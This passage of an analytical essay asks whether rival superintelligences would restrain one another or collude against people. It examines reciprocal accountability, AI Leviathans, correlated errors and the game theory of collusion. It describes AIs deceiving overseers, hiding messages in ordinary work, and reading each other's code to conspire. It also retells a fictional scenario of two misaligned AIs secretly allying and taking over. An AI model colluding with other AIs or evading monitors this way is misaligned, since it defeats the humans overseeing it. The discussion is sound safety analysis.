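These ten agents are worth about 1.4 independent ones. Adding more hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent agents can never exceed 1/ρ. Even a million agents with the same correlation would be worth only 1.4. The market was right 67.6 per cent of the time, compared with 70.2 per cent for a single agent working alone. The difference is within the margin of error, but there was no sign that the other nine agents helped.

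Errors were slightly less correlated among models from different developers. Across four model families the correlation was about 0.4, so ten agents were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Begin and colleagues traced part of the similarity to preference optimisation, a stage of training that steers a model towards answers that people or an automatic judge prefer. In one 70-billion-parameter model, this stage raised accuracy from 68 to 78 per cent and the correlation of errors from 0.47 to 0.75. The models were small by 2026 standards, and the questions were about popular misconceptions, which may lead many models to the same mistake.

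Larger commercial models may be just as alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, from three different companies, on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. Shared training data is one possible cause. But some of this similarity arises because unexpected outcomes produce similar errors even in good forecasts. If three good forecasters each give an unlikely event a 10 per cent chance and it happens, all three have the same large error, though none of them reasoned badly. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that estimates of excess agreement between models can change drastically with the choice of baseline and models.

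*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, which avoids the problem of shared surprise. According to Begin and colleagues, the study covered more than 350 models and found that errors became more correlated as models became more capable. Nobody knows whether this trend would continue up to superintelligence, but if it did, systems from separate companies would share more blind spots than today's do.

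Systems with the same blind spots may still act for different owners. KatjaGrace points out that copies of one AI might not act as one if different parties control them. Two hostile governments could run the same model, and each copy might guard its own side's secrets. The copies would count as separate systems when one government threatened the other, but as a single system if the model had a hidden flaw that made it disobey governments.

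Two rival models inside one company might differ enough in design for one to notice the other's mistakes. But the same executives could order both to stay silent, and a single break-in could compromise both.

The number of systems that would still work after a particular failure is a more useful measure than the total. Imagine seven superintelligences, of which four are copies of one company's model, two are different models from a second company, and one comes from a third. A flaw in the copied model would leave three working, a break-in at the second company would leave five, and a mistake in training data that all three companies used might leave none. Shared flaws can also make an attack more likely to succeed. The leader's 11 per cent chance of beating ten rivals depends on the results being independent. If all ten had the same weakness, it could rise to nearly 80 per cent.

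The things that keep rivals close in strength often also make them alike. A government that steals the leading project's model weights catches up almost at once, but it is then running the same model, with the same flaws. Published methods and shared training data have a similar but weaker effect. A project working alone on a very different design would provide a more independent check, but would also be more likely to finish months behind.

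## Whether a balance of power among AI systems would protect people

The argument's fourth premise is that if several superintelligences of similar strength existed, they would restrain one another. The fifth is that people would benefit. These are separate claims, although in human affairs they often hold together. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union deterred each other from nuclear attack, and most of the world benefited. But between 1946 and 1958 the United States also tested 67 nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands, and some islanders lost their homes for good. Deterrence did not protect the islanders, who had no say in the tests and no way to retaliate.

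### Reciprocal accountability

David Brin, a science fiction writer and physicist, thinks AIs could protect people by holding one another in check, which he calls reciprocal accountability. In WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, he argues that making powerful people compete under rules, as lawyers, companies and scientists do, is the only method that has ever limited their abuses. He expects that humans will soon be too slow to catch an AI that cheats, so he wants AIs to catch one another.

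Under his proposal, each powerful AI would be a separate individual with a registered name. Its identity would be tied to one physical piece of computer memory, its "soul kernel", though it could do most of its work elsewhere. Anyone could query the kernel to confirm which AI they were dealing with, and could refuse to do business with an AI that didn't have one. An AI that exposed another's misconduct would earn a reward, such as more processing power. For example, if one system secretly manipulated electricity prices, a rival could report it and collect the reward, and customers would stop using the offender.

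In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?*, Brin adds the condition that the AIs should have diverse designs and compete fairly. Foresight Institute's *Mind Children* credits an earlier version of the idea to a book of the same name by Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher. Brin repeated the proposal in January 2026 in *The future is not determined by AI’s capabilities*. He admits that he doesn't know whether it would work, but thinks nothing else could.

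The proposal's main attraction is that it doesn't require any AI to be good. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that human society already relies on arrangements like this. If he hires a contractor called Bob, he doesn't need Bob to share his goals, because he can pay Bob for the work, keep him away from the company bank account, and rely on the law to deter theft. This fails if Bob is a good enough hacker to get into the account. Brin's answer would be to have an equally good hacker guard it.

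But a reward only motivates an AI that can't take what it wants. People can offer processing power as a reward only while they control the chips. The rewards could also destroy the equality the scheme needs. If each successful report increased a system's processing power by 5 per cent, a system that made thirty more reports than its nearest rival would have more than four times as much, and the rival might no longer be able to restrain it.

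### The AI Leviathan and deterrence

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) proposes a more collective arrangement in which many AIs, with human help, would band together to stop any one of them from seizing control. He takes the idea from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argued that human groups resist tyranny because weaker members unite against anyone who tries to dominate them. Hendrycks calls the arrangement an AI Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's name for a state to which people give up power in return for protection.

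A Leviathan works only if no member is stronger than the rest combined. If four systems hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of the total power, the other three outweigh the strongest by 60 to 40. But if the system with 20 per cent stays neutral, the two sides are equal. If the strongest holds 55 per cent, the others can't stop it even if they all unite. Hendrycks warns that power is often concentrated at the top, so one system may be stronger than the rest combined. He adds that a pistol lets a weak person defeat a strong one, but a robust AI may not be vulnerable to weaker ones in this way.

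Hendrycks also recognises that the coalition would need a reason to look after people. He gives the example of reef-building corals, which shelter algae and in return receive up to 90 per cent of the organic material the algae produce. People would have little of value to offer advanced AIs, so designers might have to make the AIs depend on people, for instance by building them to function properly only if humans are doing well. He expects that competition will eventually lead to ways around this dependence. He still thinks a Leviathan may be the best defence against an AI that is already malicious, and that a group of AIs with different goals would plausibly be less risky than one powerful AI.

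The idea that AI systems could check one another draws on human groups in which hunters united against a bully. Their alliance protected them from him but did not protect the animals they hunted. A balance of power among AI systems might likewise protect the systems from one another without protecting people.

Two superintelligences might also restrain each other without a coalition, through deterrence. If each ran in hundreds of hidden data centres, and neither could destroy all of the other's in one attack, an attacker would expect painful retaliation. Peace could then last even if the two had nothing in common. But this peace would not necessarily protect people, because a superintelligence would risk war over a human city only if it cared about the city or needed something from it. West Germany was safer during the Cold War because the United States had promised to defend it and had its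 own reasons to keep the promise. People would need a similar commitment from at least one superintelligence.

### Naam's case for plural AI

The technologist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam makes a broader case for having many AI systems in *Plural AI*, a November interview (Naam, 2026). Naam, who was born in Egypt under a dictatorship, argues that concentrated power is the greatest risk and that spreading AI widely would make people safer. He groups AI with the printing press and the internet rather than with nuclear weapons. He quotes Pope Alexander VI, who warned in 1501 that printing could spread serious evils and concluded that the authorities had to control the presses. Naam thinks the pope's fear was justified only for his own institution.

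Naam doesn't expect one company to win. People stay with an operating system partly because their software and colleagues depend on it, but switching from one language model to another can take almost no effort. He thinks competition among companies with closed models reduces the danger of monopoly, and open-weight models reduce it further. Wide access also lets defenders secure their own systems, though he expects break-ins to get worse at first because attackers adapt faster. He would like people to use their AIs to check other people's AIs. For example, a hospital might use one company's model to look for flaws in software that another company's model wrote.

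*Two AI Futures to Choose From* (July 2026) puts the burden of proof on those who think AI is too dangerous for a balance of power. The essay argues that their fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments, while the fear of concentrated power rests on more than a century of history. One reader replied that diversity isn't good in itself, giving the example of a world with a great diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

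Naam has said he would change his mind if he came to believe that "an AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk". Many people who worry about superintelligence believe this, so their main disagreement with him is about what a single model could do. If they are right, his own test would count against spreading such models widely. His case is therefore much stronger for today's AI, or for somewhat better systems, than for superintelligence.

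The evidence from his test could also arrive too late, because nobody could recall the copies of a dangerous model once its developer had published the weights. And a test of one model by itself would miss models that are dangerous only in combination.

Naam's warning about concentrated power is still important, because a single superintelligence that faithfully served a few people could leave everyone else helpless. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that neither concentrated nor widely spread AI power is automatically safe, and that much depends on accountability and on whether people can contest decisions. On that view, a world of many AIs would lack the main advantage Naam hopes for if nobody could appeal their decisions.

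The science writer Matt Ridley draws a similar hope from ecology. In a speech described in the Rational Optimist Society's *Ridley*, he said that viruses and great white sharks are always trying to kill us, but none wins because other species keep each in check. He expects many "species" of AI to limit one another in the same way. But humans escaped such limits and drove many other species to extinction. Even where the limits hold, a reef can keep its balance of predators for centuries while particular kinds of fish die out.

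### Whether some systems would be aligned

A balance would be more promising if at least one of the superintelligences were aligned, which seems likely if there are enough of them. Suppose each of ten systems has an independent 10 per cent chance of being aligned. The chance that all ten are misaligned is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent, so the chance that at least one is aligned is about 65 per cent.

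But the chances may not be independent, because developers use similar methods and data. If all ten systems succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one is aligned stays at 10 per cent. For a case in between, suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the methods everyone uses are basically sound. If they are, each system has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned; otherwise, every system is misaligned. Each system's overall chance is still 10 per cent, but even a thousand systems could not raise the chance of at least one being aligned above 20 per cent.

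| How the chances are related | One system | Ten systems | A hundred systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% |
| Partly shared, as in the example | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Fully shared | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The same calculation can make having many systems look dangerous. If each of ten systems has an independent 90 per cent chance of being aligned, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one is misaligned. That figure matters more where a single attacker can do irreparable harm, as with Bostrom's cheap microbe.

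Aligned systems would probably be in the minority if alignment is as hard as the first example assumes. If each of ten systems independently has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, the chance that six or more are aligned is about one in 7,000. So the hopeful argument holds only if an aligned minority could protect people.

An aligned system might be able to protect people, because it would not have to defeat all its rivals. A commenter on *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* suggests that preventing anyone else from taking control of the world might be much easier than taking control of it forever. An aligned system could also bargain. Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's light, so in the long run a system with a tenth of all resources could offer its rivals far more than they would lose by leaving Earth alone. That could work if the rivals were indifferent to people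 rather than hostile, and if they kept their promises.

The bargain would be hardest to make early on, when nearly all the factories and power stations that the rivals want are on Earth. Caring about people would also give the aligned system a weakness. A rival could demand half its chips and threaten to release a deadly human disease if it refused. A system indifferent to people would ignore the threat, but an aligned one would have to either give up power it needs to protect people or let many of them die.

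Competition might also weaken the aligned system. A participant in *Conversation with plex* (2025) argues that if powerful AIs are self-interested, those that devote fewer resources to looking after humans will eventually outcompete those that devote more. He contrasts this with the Culture, the society in Iain M. Banks's science fiction novels, where very powerful AIs called Minds would unite against any Mind that did something repulsive. He thinks this works because the Minds are all committed to the good of sentient beings, which makes them more like a singleton than a group of rivals.

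How fast the aligned system would fall behind depends on how much of its resources it uses to care for people. Suppose two systems start with equal resources and double whatever they invest in each round. If one gives 5 per cent of its resources to people before every round, it is 60 per cent as large as its rival after ten rounds and 8 per cent as large after fifty. But if it gives a fixed amount before every round, equal to 5 per cent of its original resources, that amount soon becomes a trivial share of what it has, and it stays about 90 per cent as large. Competition is therefore much less threatening if people need a fixed amount to live well, provided that the aligned system survives the first few rounds.

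### What happens to those outside the balance

If none of the superintelligences cares about people, people's safety depends on how a group of rivals treats much weaker outsiders. Carlsmith observes that chimpanzees have lost power to humans even though no single human rules the world. Competition among humans rarely helps chimpanzees. Two logging companies competing for the same forest may cut it down faster than one would. People who protect chimpanzees usually do so because they care about them or earn money from visitors.

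European colonialism is a closer analogy, because the colonized peoples could negotiate, trade and fight. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, rival powers agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa, and no African ruler took part. By 1914, Europeans controlled almost the whole continent apart from Ethiopia and Liberia. The great powers of Europe did not go to war with one another between 1871 and 1914, and this restraint made it easier for them to divide other people's land.

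Some weaker states benefited from rivalry between European empires. Siam, now Thailand, kept its independence partly because Britain and France both wanted a buffer between their colonies, though it had to give up territory to both. Ethiopia bought modern rifles from European suppliers and defeated an Italian army in 1896. These states had something the rivals wanted or were hard to conquer. While people still controlled chips and power stations, they might have similar leverage over superintelligences, but it would shrink as machines took over the work.

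Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares expect people to have almost no leverage. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine a city where the law gives mice most of the property and all the big decisions, and humans are supposed to obey. The mice vote by running across a board of written options. Nobody could say exactly how the arrangement would end, but Yudkowsky and Soares predict that the humans would soon hold nearly all the power. They think a world where superintelligences obeyed human owners would be just as unstable.

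The comparison leaves out that mice did not create humans or choose what humans care about. Human societies also let some of their weakest members own property. A baby can inherit a fortune, and although the adults who manage it could easily outwit her, other adults would punish them for stealing it. This works because most adults care about babies. An AI society might treat people the same way if enough of its members cared about them, so the outcome again depends on alignment.

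### Whether AIs would uphold human property rights

Some people think that even selfish AIs would respect human property. They argue that if the strongest system could take a factory from its human owner, weaker systems would fear losing their own factories next. The weaker systems would therefore defend a general rule against theft, which would also protect people.

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein make a related argument in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), though theirs relies on trade between people and AIs. Without legal rights, an AI that expects people to shut it down has a reason to strike first, and people who expect an attack have a reason to shut it down first. Both sides would be better off at peace, but neither can trust the other. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI that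 earned money by designing medicines, for example, could then lose its savings and its customers if it started a war.

A balance of power among AI systems might protect people well while AIs need human customers, workers and courts. The case is weaker for a superintelligence that could run the economy alone, because it might be able to take what it wants instead of trading for it. If a farmer's grain were worth 5 a year to it, his land were worth 100 a year as a site for solar panels, and seizing the land cost 10, it would gain more by taking the land than by trading for the grain. Economists argue that a more productive party can still gain by trading with a less productive one, since each can specialise in what it does relatively well, but this argument only compares trading with leaving the other party alone.

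Other AIs might not object if one of them stole from people. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a man taking eggs from his own hen, which doesn't make his neighbours think he will steal from them. AIs could agree to respect one another's property but not people's, particularly if they could make binding agreements, by inspecting one another's minds or in some other way. Human history supports this argument. Before 1865, courts in the southern United States protected white people's property and treated enslaved people as part of it.

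The objection is weaker where human and AI property are hard to separate. If an AI had lent money to a company with thousands of human shareholders, seizing the company could wipe out the loan. A weak AI might also worry that the strongest would one day treat it the way they treated people. These concerns would discourage theft and might protect people for some time. But AIs that could redesign themselves could probably also write contracts that protected only their own claims.

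AI property rights also carry a risk, because an AI that was allowed to save could save up for an attack. Hendrycks advises against giving AIs rights for the next several decades, partly because early limits on people's power to shape AI could put people in a position they can't win. He therefore disagrees with Salib and Goldstein about whether owning property would do more to encourage an AI to stay peaceful or to help it attack.

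### When the balance breaks down

A conflict between superintelligences could harm people even if it had nothing to do with them. In 1914 Germany invaded Belgium, whose neutrality the great powers had guaranteed by treaty, because it lay on the way to France. People would be in a similar position if superintelligences fought over electricity, since hospitals and water pumps use the same grids as data centres. An AI cutting off its rival's power might leave hospitals no time to start their generators. The fighting could also end before any government worked out who started it.

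Adding superintelligences can make such a conflict more likely, even though it makes it harder for any one of them to conquer the rest. Two systems form only one pair, but ten form 45. In an invented example where each pair has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of going to war in a given year, the chance of at least one war among ten systems is about 4 per cent a year and 59 per cent over twenty years. A strong coalition could lower the risk by punishing whoever attacked first, but if it failed to deter the attacker, its members would join the war and the fighting would spread.

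Recovery could also be harder than after a human war. Human armies destroy farms and hospitals, but the people on both sides need them and usually rebuild them. Two superintelligences could make peace, repair their data centres and leave the farms and hospitals in ruins.

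## Why superintelligences might join forces against humans

People could lose out if superintelligences reached a friendly agreement with one another, as well as if they went to war. The fourth premise, that superintelligences would have reason to restrain one another, fails if each would gain more by working with the others than by exposing them.

In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky imagines twenty superintelligences with different goals sharing the world with humanity. He thinks the obvious result is that "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity".

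In one of his examples, one AI designs microscopic machines and a second checks the designs for danger. The designer secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and the checker secretly wants to fill it with paperclips. Their owner expects the checker to expose a dangerous design, because a universe of staples is worthless to the checker. But the designer could offer the checker half the universe in return for its approval, which is far more than the checker would ever get by being honest. Both AIs would do better under this deal than if the checker exposed the design.

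The weak point of this plan is that the designer could break its promise and keep everything once the machines exist, because it would no longer need the checker. Human criminals have the same problem trusting one another, which is why the police can often persuade one to testify against another. Yudkowsky and others have suggested several ways for superintelligences to solve this problem. Mathematical proofs support some of them, at least for very simple programs, while others are only plausible.

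### Reading one another's code

Each AI could read the other's program before deciding whether to trust it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies this possibility with the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle about cooperation. Suppose two AIs know of each other's misconduct, and each must either stay silent or report the other to their overseers. The table uses the payoffs from the paper's experiments, with the first AI's payoff listed first.

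| | Second AI stays silent | Second AI reports |
|---|---|---|
| First AI stays silent | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| First AI reports | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the AIs can't inspect each other's workings, each does better by reporting, whatever the other does. It gets 3 instead of 2 if the other stays silent, and 0 instead of −1 if the other reports. So both report, as their overseers want, and each gets 0.

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed that this can change if each player acts through a program that reads the other player's program. One such program stays silent if the other program is an exact copy of itself, and otherwise reports. If both players use it, both get 2. If one player switches to any other program, the opponent's program reports, and the player who switched gets 0 at best. Neither player gains by switching, so Tennenholtz called the pair of programs a program equilibrium.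 *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the rule back to a 1984 paper.

A rule of cooperating only with programs that have identical code would be useless to AIs from different companies, whose code is never the same. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two programs following this rule would betray each other merely because one was written in C++ and the other in Python.

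A more flexible program looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will stay silent towards it. If it finds one within a set length, it stays silent too, and otherwise it reports. No opponent can exploit this program, because it stays silent only after proving that the opponent will too. The outcome is less obvious when two of these programs meet, since each seems to be waiting for the other.

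Both programs stay silent if the permitted proofs are long enough. If there were a short enough proof of the claim that both will stay silent, both programs would find it and stay silent, so the claim would be true. This conditional can itself be proved from the programs' code. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, a formal system that can prove "if this claim has a proof, then it is true" can also prove the claim. So the proof exists, both programs find it, and neither reports the other. The 2016 paper proved a version of the theorem for programs that can search only a limited number of proofs.

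Cooperation is possible in this model but not guaranteed. Two programs that always report are still in equilibrium, since neither gains by changing alone. Duclaux and colleagues also prove that the original dilemma returns if each player can swap its program for one that looks the same to its opponent but acts differently. For example, an AI could show its rival an honest program while a different one controlled its weapons from a hidden data centre.

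AIs might not need full knowledge of one another to collude, though. Duclaux and colleagues ran simulations with eight small programs, each of which received only a clue about which program it was facing. In one set of runs, a program stayed silent only if it was at least 80 per cent sure that its opponent was one it would cooperate with. When the clues removed 47 per cent of the uncertainty about the opponent, both programs reported in every equilibrium. At 48 per cent, an equilibrium with complete silence appeared, and every simulated population ended up in one. A small increase in what AIs know about one another might therefore lead them to collude instead of reporting.

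But Duclaux and colleagues call these programs toys, and nobody can prove in this way how a modern AI, a network of billions of numbers, will behave. Yudkowsky thinks superintelligences could reason about one another's code using probabilities instead of proofs. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that they might also redesign themselves to be easier for other AIs to read. The mathematics shows that rivals who can read each other may be able to trust each other, but the idea that superintelligences could read each other well enough is still a conjecture.

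### Building a successor

Two AIs that don't trust each other might build a third that they both trust. This successor would pursue an agreed mixture of their goals, such as making 60 per cent staples and 40 per cent paperclips. Each AI would first have to describe its goals precisely. The two would then agree on the proportions, design the successor together and inspect every part of it. They would then hand over their chips, factories and weapons to it, leaving neither with the means to break the deal.

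In Yudkowsky's example, the designer could hide the successor AI in its plans for the microscopic machines. The checker could see that this AI would divide the universe between the designer and the checker, but humans reading the same plans could not.

The handover is dangerous for both sides, because the first to give up its weapons could not defend itself against the other. AI 2027, a fictional scenario from 2025, suggests doing it in stages. If one side breaks the agreement after each has put the successor in charge of 30 per cent of its infrastructure, that side has to fight that 30 per cent of its own infrastructure as well as everything its rival has. Hiding some data centres is also risky, because the successor would soon run most of the cheating side's country and would hunt for them.

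The scenario goes on to imagine such a deal between Agent-5, built by an American company called OpenBrain, and DeepCent-2, built by its Chinese competitor. Both AIs are misaligned, in different ways. DeepCent-2 recognises what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same, and in 2028 they secretly agree to support each other against humans. Each warns its own country's military about the other country's terrifying new weapons, and both governments respond by giving their AIs more control.

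In the story, the AIs propose peace in 2029. Both countries will replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to want everyone to flourish. International monitors watch the Americans replace Agent-5 on all their chips. But Consensus-1 is a compromise between the two misaligned AIs, and the following year it kills nearly everyone. The monitors can confirm which chips are running the new system, but they have no way of knowing what it wants.

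The story is an illustration, not evidence that such a deal would happen. It also assumes that the AIs can build a superintelligence with the goals they choose, which their makers failed to do. If this is hard even for superintelligences, each AI would have reason to fear that the successor would betray it, and might prefer an uneasy truce with a rival it knew.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people could join in building a successor, because people couldn't tell an honest design from one that would cheat them. If people could tell the difference, they could probably have built a trustworthy AI in the first place and would not need rival AIs to protect them.

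A successor could still give people a share if one of its builders wanted that or needed human consent. AI Futures' *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later work of fiction, starts with three American companies only a month apart, so a deal would need more parties. One comment on the story describes a treaty AI that limits one misaligned system to 25 per cent of the resources in space and another to 50 per cent. People would trade and distribute the rest.

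### Reasoning alike without communicating

Another argument is that superintelligences could conspire without communicating. It starts with an AI playing the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself that has the same information. Both will make the same choice, so either both get 2 or both get 0, which seems a good reason to stay silent.

Philosophers disagree about whether an AI has a reason not to report when its copy is likely to make the same choice. Some argue that the AI should report and take the extra point, because its decision does not cause the copy's. According to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, most of the literature on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about how to choose when someone has already predicted the choice, deals with this question.

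The argument then extends from copies to superintelligences in general. For any situation and set of goals, some ways of making decisions work better than others. As AIs improve, they should all get closer to the best one, whatever their original design. Each could then predict what the others will do by examining its own reasoning. If it decides to join a conspiracy against humans and share the gains fairly, it can expect the others to decide the same. People would be left out because they don't reason this way and can't predict AIs that do.

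This style of reasoning favors silence only if the AIs are similar enough. Suppose an AI accepts the reasoning and thinks there is a probability p that the other will make the same choice. With the payoffs in the table, it expects 2p − (1 − p) from silence and 3(1 − p) from reporting, so silence is better if p is greater than two-thirds. A probability that high is plausible for copies of one model, which are the most worrying case, but much less certain for AIs with different designs and information.

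Even two perfect reasoners might fail to agree on the details. If one AI controls 70 per cent of the world's chips and the other 30 per cent, the first might think a fair division follows the number of chips, while the second expects half. Together they would claim 120 per cent. Reasoning alike could also prevent a conspiracy, because the AIs might all conclude that the others are going to report them. Nobody has proved that superintelligences with different goals would settle on the same conspiracy, and this route to an agreement rests on more speculative assumptions than any other.

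### Negotiating faster than people can

The AIs might not need unusual theories of decision-making to cooperate, because they could talk to each other. Suppose a government official secretly offers one AI a tenth of all future resources if it exposes a rival, and asks for an answer the next morning. The AI thinks so much faster than she does that one night is equivalent to many weeks for it. It tells the rival about the offer, and the rival promises it a fifth. They negotiate the amount, settle other disputes, and plan for every objection the official might raise. By morning, her offer has only increased the share the AI would demand for exposing its rival.

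On this view, strong parties that dislike each other often still cooperate to exploit weak ones, because the strong parties meet more often and understand each other better. Each round of talks lets them improve the bargain for themselves, and the people who are absent can't object. For example, rival European powers negotiated the division of Africa in Berlin without any Africans present.

Even if overseers forbid the AIs to talk to one another, AIs that exchange ordinary work might hide messages in their choice of words, or in slightly odd programming habits that only another superintelligence would notice. A third AI assigned to look for such messages could find one that persuades it to join the conspiracy. In the attack on Hugging Face in July, agents cooperated by sharing information without being told to, though this is much easier than keeping a bargain over the future of the world.

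No theorem supports the argument from speed, but it depends only on things that already happen among humans. Its weakness is that fast negotiation doesn't create trust. Two AIs could discuss a million versions of a treaty in an hour and still have no reason to believe each other. People can also make up for being slow by announcing an offer in advance, such as a law that guarantees a reward to any AI that exposes a plot. They wouldn't have to negotiate over it, although the plotters could still try to offer more.

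### What people could offer instead

Whether the plotters would succeed depends partly on how much they want. Suppose two AIs have an 80 per cent chance of seizing all resources, which they would split equally, and get nothing if they fail. People offer one of them a guaranteed 10 per cent of all resources if it refuses to take part. Let having all resources be worth 1 to that AI and having none be worth 0.

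If the AI values resources in proportion to their amount, the offer is worth 0.1 to it. Joining the plot is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the offer fails. People would have to offer it more than 40 per cent of all resources. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible might value resources this way, because the last ton of metal makes as many paperclips as the first.

Other AIs might get most of what they want from a small share. An AI that mainly wanted to keep running and solve mathematical problems might value 10 per cent of all resources at 0.75 and half of them at 0.9. With an 80 per cent chance of success, joining the plot would be worth 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The offer of 10 per cent is worth 0.75, so the AI should accept it.

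But the AI has to believe that people will keep their word. If it thinks the promise has a probability q of being kept, and it would get nothing if the promise were broken, the offer is worth 0.75q, which exceeds 0.72 only if q is greater than 0.96. Few human promises about the distant future deserve so much confidence. A new government could cancel the deal, and an AI can't inspect a parliament's intentions the way it might inspect a program. The contracts and property rights that Salib and Goldstein propose would help if people had a record of honouring them.

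The offer also has to come early. The plot is worth more than 0.75 once its chance of success rises above 0.75 ÷ 0.9, or about 83 per cent. From then on, a share of 10 per cent would not tempt the AI even if it trusted people completely.

If a refusal would leave the other plotter with nothing, it might respond by offering its partner nearly all of the spoils, which would raise the value of joining to almost 0.8. People would then have to offer something worth more than that. In this example a quarter of all resources would be enough, because even if value rose at a constant rate between a 10 per cent share and a 50 per cent share, a quarter would be worth slightly more than 0.8. People could therefore still outbid the plotter, though not if the partner valued resources in proportion to their amount.

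A larger conspiracy is easier to break up by rewarding an informer. If twenty AIs each value resources in proportion to the amount they get, an equal share in the plot is worth only 0.8 ÷ 20 = 0.04 to each. A reward of 10 per cent of all resources for the first to inform would be worth more than twice as much.

But if the AIs could read one another's code, the reward might stop working. Each could run a program that informs as soon as it detects that another program is about to. An AI that planned to inform would then be racing nineteen others for a single reward, and its expected gain would be 0.1 ÷ 20 = 0.005, so it would do better to stay in the plot. This is one reason Drexler's conditions for preventing collusion include limits on what AI systems can communicate and know about one another.

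### Whether rival AIs have anything to gain together

One reply to Yudkowsky is that AIs with different goals would be natural enemies, because a galaxy that one AI fills with staples can't be filled with paperclips by another. If this conflict were all that affected their payoffs, the AIs would be in a constant-sum game, in which the players' payoffs always add up to the same total. Two players in such a game have nothing to gain by cooperating, because anything that helps one hurts the other equally.

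The table shows the possible outcomes for two AIs that value resources in proportion to their amount.

| Outcome | Staple AI | Paperclip AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The staple AI gets everything | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The paperclip AI gets everything | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| They split everything | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| People shut both down | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Because of the last row, the game is not constant-sum. Even a coin toss for the universe is worth 0.5 to each AI, and being shut down is worth 0, so both would gain by defeating people first and competing with each other afterwards. This is also why the plot in the earlier example was worth 0.4 to each of them.

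Those who call the game constant-sum usually assume that humans will lose in any case and that the only uncertainty is which AI will win. Under that assumption, the last row drops out and the game is constant-sum across the other three. But once humans have lost, a conflict between the AIs would come too late to help them. While humans can still shut both AIs down, the AIs share an interest in taking that power away.

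Even without humans, a contest between two AIs is constant-sum only if fighting destroys nothing and each AI values resources in proportion to their amount. If each values all the resources at 1 and half of them at 0.9, an even split gives the two a total of 1.8, compared with 1 if one takes everything. Such AIs might keep the peace with each other indefinitely.

Developers could try to make two AIs enemies by giving them exactly opposite goals. If one wanted as many staples as possible and the other wanted as few as possible, the second would rather see both shut down than let the first have half the universe. But developers can't yet set an AI's goals so precisely, and roughly opposite goals may still let the AIs make a deal. For example, if a checker gained a point for every fault it found and a designer lost one, the two could still agree to take over the computer that keeps the score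 and give themselves as many points as they liked.

### An alliance between people and one of the AIs

If two AIs can unite against people, one of them can also side with people against the other. Suppose people still control enough chips and power stations that, with one AI's help, they would have a 0.8 chance of defeating the other. If people asked for only 30 per cent of all resources, the AI helping them would expect to get 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 of the total. It would expect only 0.4 from an equal split with the other AI, so people could be the more attractive ally because they ask for less.

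People might also be easier to cheat than a rival superintelligence. After the victory, a rival could defend its half, but people might be unable to defend their 30 per cent. Their partner would by then be the only superintelligence left, making the outcome unipolar. An AI could therefore choose people as allies because it didn't intend to share with them for long.

Yudkowsky thinks people could not join such an alliance safely, because they can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. That sets a high standard, since people constantly cooperate with others whose minds they can't read. A buyer who doesn't trust a builder can pay for a house in stages, and people could release chips to an AI in stages as it kept its side of the bargain. This protects them only while they hold something back that the AI needs and can't seize. It would also help if the AI was partly aligned, since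 it would share some of their goals and have less reason to turn on them.

An alliance with people is therefore possible, but it won't always be as likely as an alliance between AIs. People would have the best chance of one early on, while they still controlled the chips and before the AIs could read one another. Their position would worsen as the AIs got better at verifying one another's promises, unless people became similarly able to check what an AI really wanted.

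## Arrangements meant to make collusion fail

Whether superintelligences collude depends partly on choices people could make before switching any of them on, such as how many systems to build, what each one knows and which others it can talk to. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler argues that designers who make these choices well can prevent collusion, however intelligent the systems are. He restated the argument in AI Prospects in 2025.

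### Superhuman ability without a single agent

Drexler describes intelligence as a resource that people can divide among tasks, much as a large engineering firm does work that none of its employees could do alone. He denies that superhuman AI has to be a single agent that makes and carries out its own plans, which is how most accounts describe superintelligence.

Suppose a city wants protection from floods. Under Drexler's scheme, several AI systems would each propose a plan, and others would compete to find faults in the plans. The city council would choose a plan, with advice from still other systems. Specialised systems would then carry it out in small steps, each with a budget and a deadline. One might survey the riverbed and another order the steel. Monitoring systems would report progress to the council, which could change the plan. No AI system would have the lasting goal of protecting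 the city.

Drexler points out that the scheme divides up roles without limiting how capable each system can be, so a superhuman model could fill any role.

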